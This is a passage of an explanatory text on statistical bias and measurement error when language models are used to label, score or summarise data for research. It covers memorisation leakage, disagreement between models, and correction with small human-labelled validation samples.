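| Mean error | | | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | | | 187.5 | 87.5 | 62.5 |

The constant removes the average shortfall, although it makes the estimate for job 1 worse. The line does better because the tickets for longer jobs left out more work. But jobs 3 and 4 both have an estimate of 40, so any formula that uses only the estimate must correct them by the same amount, even though job 3 had 5 missing hours and job 4 had 25. A better prompt, like the one in the fan surveys, could not supply the missing hours.

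Both corrections also leave the comparison between the teams wrong. Team B's jobs took 15 hours longer on average, but the model's estimates average 30 hours for both teams before correction and 40 hours after either correction.

If the company corrects each team separately, it adds 2.5 hours to Team A's estimates and 17.5 to Team B's. Both averages are then right, and the mean squared error falls to 31.25. This works because knowing the team helps identify which jobs had a lot of missing work. Hullman and colleagues describe a general version, in which a researcher predicts the model's error from whatever she knows about each item and subtracts that predicted error.

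### Prediction and measurement

Ludwig and colleagues distinguish two uses of language models that need different safeguards. In a prediction problem, a researcher uses text to predict an outcome, such as a share price, and compares the predictions with what happened, so she needs to rule out leakage. In a measurement problem, she uses the model to turn text into a variable for further analysis, for example by labelling headlines as good or bad news and then relating the labels to share prices. This requires validation data, a sample of items that she has also labelled by a method she trusts.

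To test for leakage, researchers gave GPT-4o the first half of a text and asked for the rest. It completed 60 of 10,000 headlines from 2019 word for word, and 73 when they told it to ignore later information. It also completed 344 descriptions of bills in Congress exactly. GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House of Representatives 91.2 per cent of the time, but this is weaker evidence of leakage than it looks, because only 7.4 per cent of the bills passed and predicting failure every time would have been right slightly more often.

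To study measurement, Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models each use nine prompts to label headlines from 2019 as positive, negative or neutral for the company. They then estimated how the labels related to the company's share returns over the next one, five and ten days. Changing the model or prompt altered the size of the estimated relationship, and sometimes its direction, even though the headlines and returns stayed the same. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) warn that such choices can lead researchers to find effects that do not exist or miss real ones.

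One-sided errors distort results differently when the estimates are used to explain another variable. If the model's errors are otherwise unrelated to the outcome, the fitted coefficient equals the true coefficient times the slope from regressing the true values on the estimates. A slope of 0.5, which means the estimates are twice as spread out as they should be, therefore halves the apparent effect, while a slope of 2, which means they are too compressed, doubles it.

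*Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) measured how much of the disagreement between models could be removed by shifting each model's scores by a constant. Seven models from different companies scored transcripts of 1,946 earnings calls, in which managers answer analysts' questions. The scores covered 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk. On average, 34 per cent of the variation in scores came from differences the models agreed on between transcripts. Another 33 per cent came from some models consistently scoring higher than others, which a separate constant for each model would remove. The remaining 32 per cent came from models reacting differently to particular transcripts, which no constant could remove.

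The relationship between sentiment and share returns had the same sign for every model, but its size varied by up to 60 per cent. For some other measures, the sign depended on the model. Averaging the models made the rankings of transcripts more stable than the scores.

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, found a similar problem with scores for how exposed occupations are to AI. The average scores from three leading models differed by a factor of up to 3.6. One county-level estimate was significantly negative with one model's scores and positive but not significant with another's. If the scores had differed only by a constant or a positive multiple, the estimate from an ordinary linear regression would have kept its sign.

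### Omission and injection

A model can also change a document's content when summarising it. In *LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error*, Grieser, Cookson, Fathollahi and Venugopal (2026) distinguish omission, in which the model leaves out something from the source, from injection, in which it adds something that is not in the source.

LeCompte's *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text* describes a study in which GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini, Phi-4 and Llama-3.3-70B summarised earnings call transcripts and the risk sections of annual reports from S&P 500 companies between 2005 and 2024. The researchers examined how the rates of omission and injection affected the summaries. Boustanifar and Mansouri point out that they studied a different problem, because two models can both preserve a document's information and still score it differently.

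How omissions affect a conclusion depends on where they fall. If a model left two risks out of every summary, the count of risks would be two too low for every company, but comparisons between companies would still be right. If it left out more from longer reports, companies with long reports would look safer than they are. Injection could raise the counts instead, and it could also be a form of recall if a model adds facts it learned in training about a famous company.

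Comparing each summary with its source would reveal both kinds of error, but not whether the source itself left something out. If a fan's comment never mentions the comfortable seats, that signal is omitted even if the model summarises the comment faithfully.

### Correcting with a small sample of true values

The method that Ludwig and colleagues recommend has four steps. The model labels every item. The researcher then picks a random sample and labels it by the method she trusts. On that sample, she calculates the model's errors and checks how they vary with the thing she is studying, such as the group. Finally, she subtracts that pattern from the result for the full set:

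corrected difference = difference in the model's averages − difference in its mean errors

For the donations, the model's averages differ by 2. If the mean errors in the sample are +0.5 and −0.5, the corrected difference is 2 − 1 = 1.

Ludwig and colleagues tested this on bills that trained people had already labelled by policy topic. They drew 5,000 bills, kept the human labels for only 250, and estimated how a bill's topic related to facts about the bill, such as its sponsor's party. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of topic, fact, model and prompt. The uncorrected estimates were often badly biased. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the right answer about 95 per cent of the time. The corrected estimates were also more accurate on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Keeping only 125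 human labels gave similar results.

This kind of correction also makes it harder to get a desired result by trying many prompts, because every corrected prompt and model gives an estimate of the same quantity, though some are more precise than others.

How much the model adds depends on how well its estimates follow the true values. Suppose a researcher wants an average and has n true values and a practically unlimited number of model estimates. With the best weighting, the result is as precise as one from

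n / (1 − correlation²)

true values alone. A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 true values worth about 133, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them worth about 526. A constant bias does not affect the correlation, so a model that is always ten hours too low is as useful here as an unbiased one. The scatter that missing information leaves behind is what limits the gain.

Gains have been modest when models predict human behaviour. Hullman and colleagues cite a study that added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combination was at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions alone. They warn that a researcher who has collected enough human answers to estimate the model's bias reliably may not need the model.

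The labels in the sample may be wrong. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) notes that two people rarely agree completely on whether a television advertisement tells a story. Correcting a model towards people's labels reproduces their errors. This matters less for the baseball surveys, where the target is the number the fan gave.

Researchers who have several models check one another may still need human labels, because the models' errors are not independent. In *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, Dell and Rambachan (2026) explain that three models can be enough to work out how common a yes-or-no label is if their errors are independent and each is more likely to answer "yes" when the true answer is yes. But they cite a comparison of 349 models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by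 chance. They also found strongly related errors when models labelled bills and speeches about immigration.

### Corrections that fail on new items

A company that fits a correction on old jobs needs to know whether the model had memorised any of them. In the audit of invented jobs, the mixed model's estimates were 10 hours too low for old jobs, which it had partly memorised, and 20 hours too low for new ones. Adding 10 hours would make the old estimates right on average but leave the new ones 10 hours too low. If the model had memorised the old answers perfectly, the old jobs would have shown no error to correct, and the new estimates would have stayed 20 hours too low.

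GPT-4o's estimates of the S&P 500 were almost unbiased before the training cutoff and far too low afterwards, so a correction based on the earlier values would have barely changed the later estimates.

Memorisation does less harm if the researcher only wants to describe the old items. Ludwig and colleagues point out that a random sample from a fixed collection represents the whole collection, including whatever the model has memorised. A correction estimated from 250 randomly chosen old bills can therefore work for the other old bills but fail for next year's.

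Even when no answers are memorised, applying a correction to new items requires an assumption about what stays the same. Suppose a company checked 1,000 comments last year and found 100 complaints. A model had flagged 80 of the complaints and 90 of the other 900 comments. This year, it flags 450 of 1,000 new, unchecked comments.

| What stays the same | Calculation | Estimated complaints |
|---|---|---|
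| The chance that a flagged or unflagged comment is a complaint | 450 × 80/170 + 550 × 20/830 | 225 |
| The chance that the model flags a complaint or another comment | (450 − 0.1 × 1,000) / (0.8 − 0.1) | 500 |

Dell and Rambachan prove that both assumptions can hold only if complaints are equally common in the two years or the flags identify them perfectly. They suggest choosing between the assumptions by asking how the evidence arises. A burned field looks different in a satellite image because it burned, so it is reasonable to assume that burned fields would look similar elsewhere. Phone records only help to predict poverty, so it may be safer to assume that a given prediction means the same thing in both places. By that reasoning, the estimate of 500 seems more plausible for the comments, since customers write complaints because they are unhappy. A ticket written before a job starts is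 more like the phone records.

If the model had seen last year's answers, neither assumption is safe, because it probably caught more complaints last year than it does now and its flags were probably more reliable. The company can avoid relying on either assumption by checking a random sample of this year's comments.
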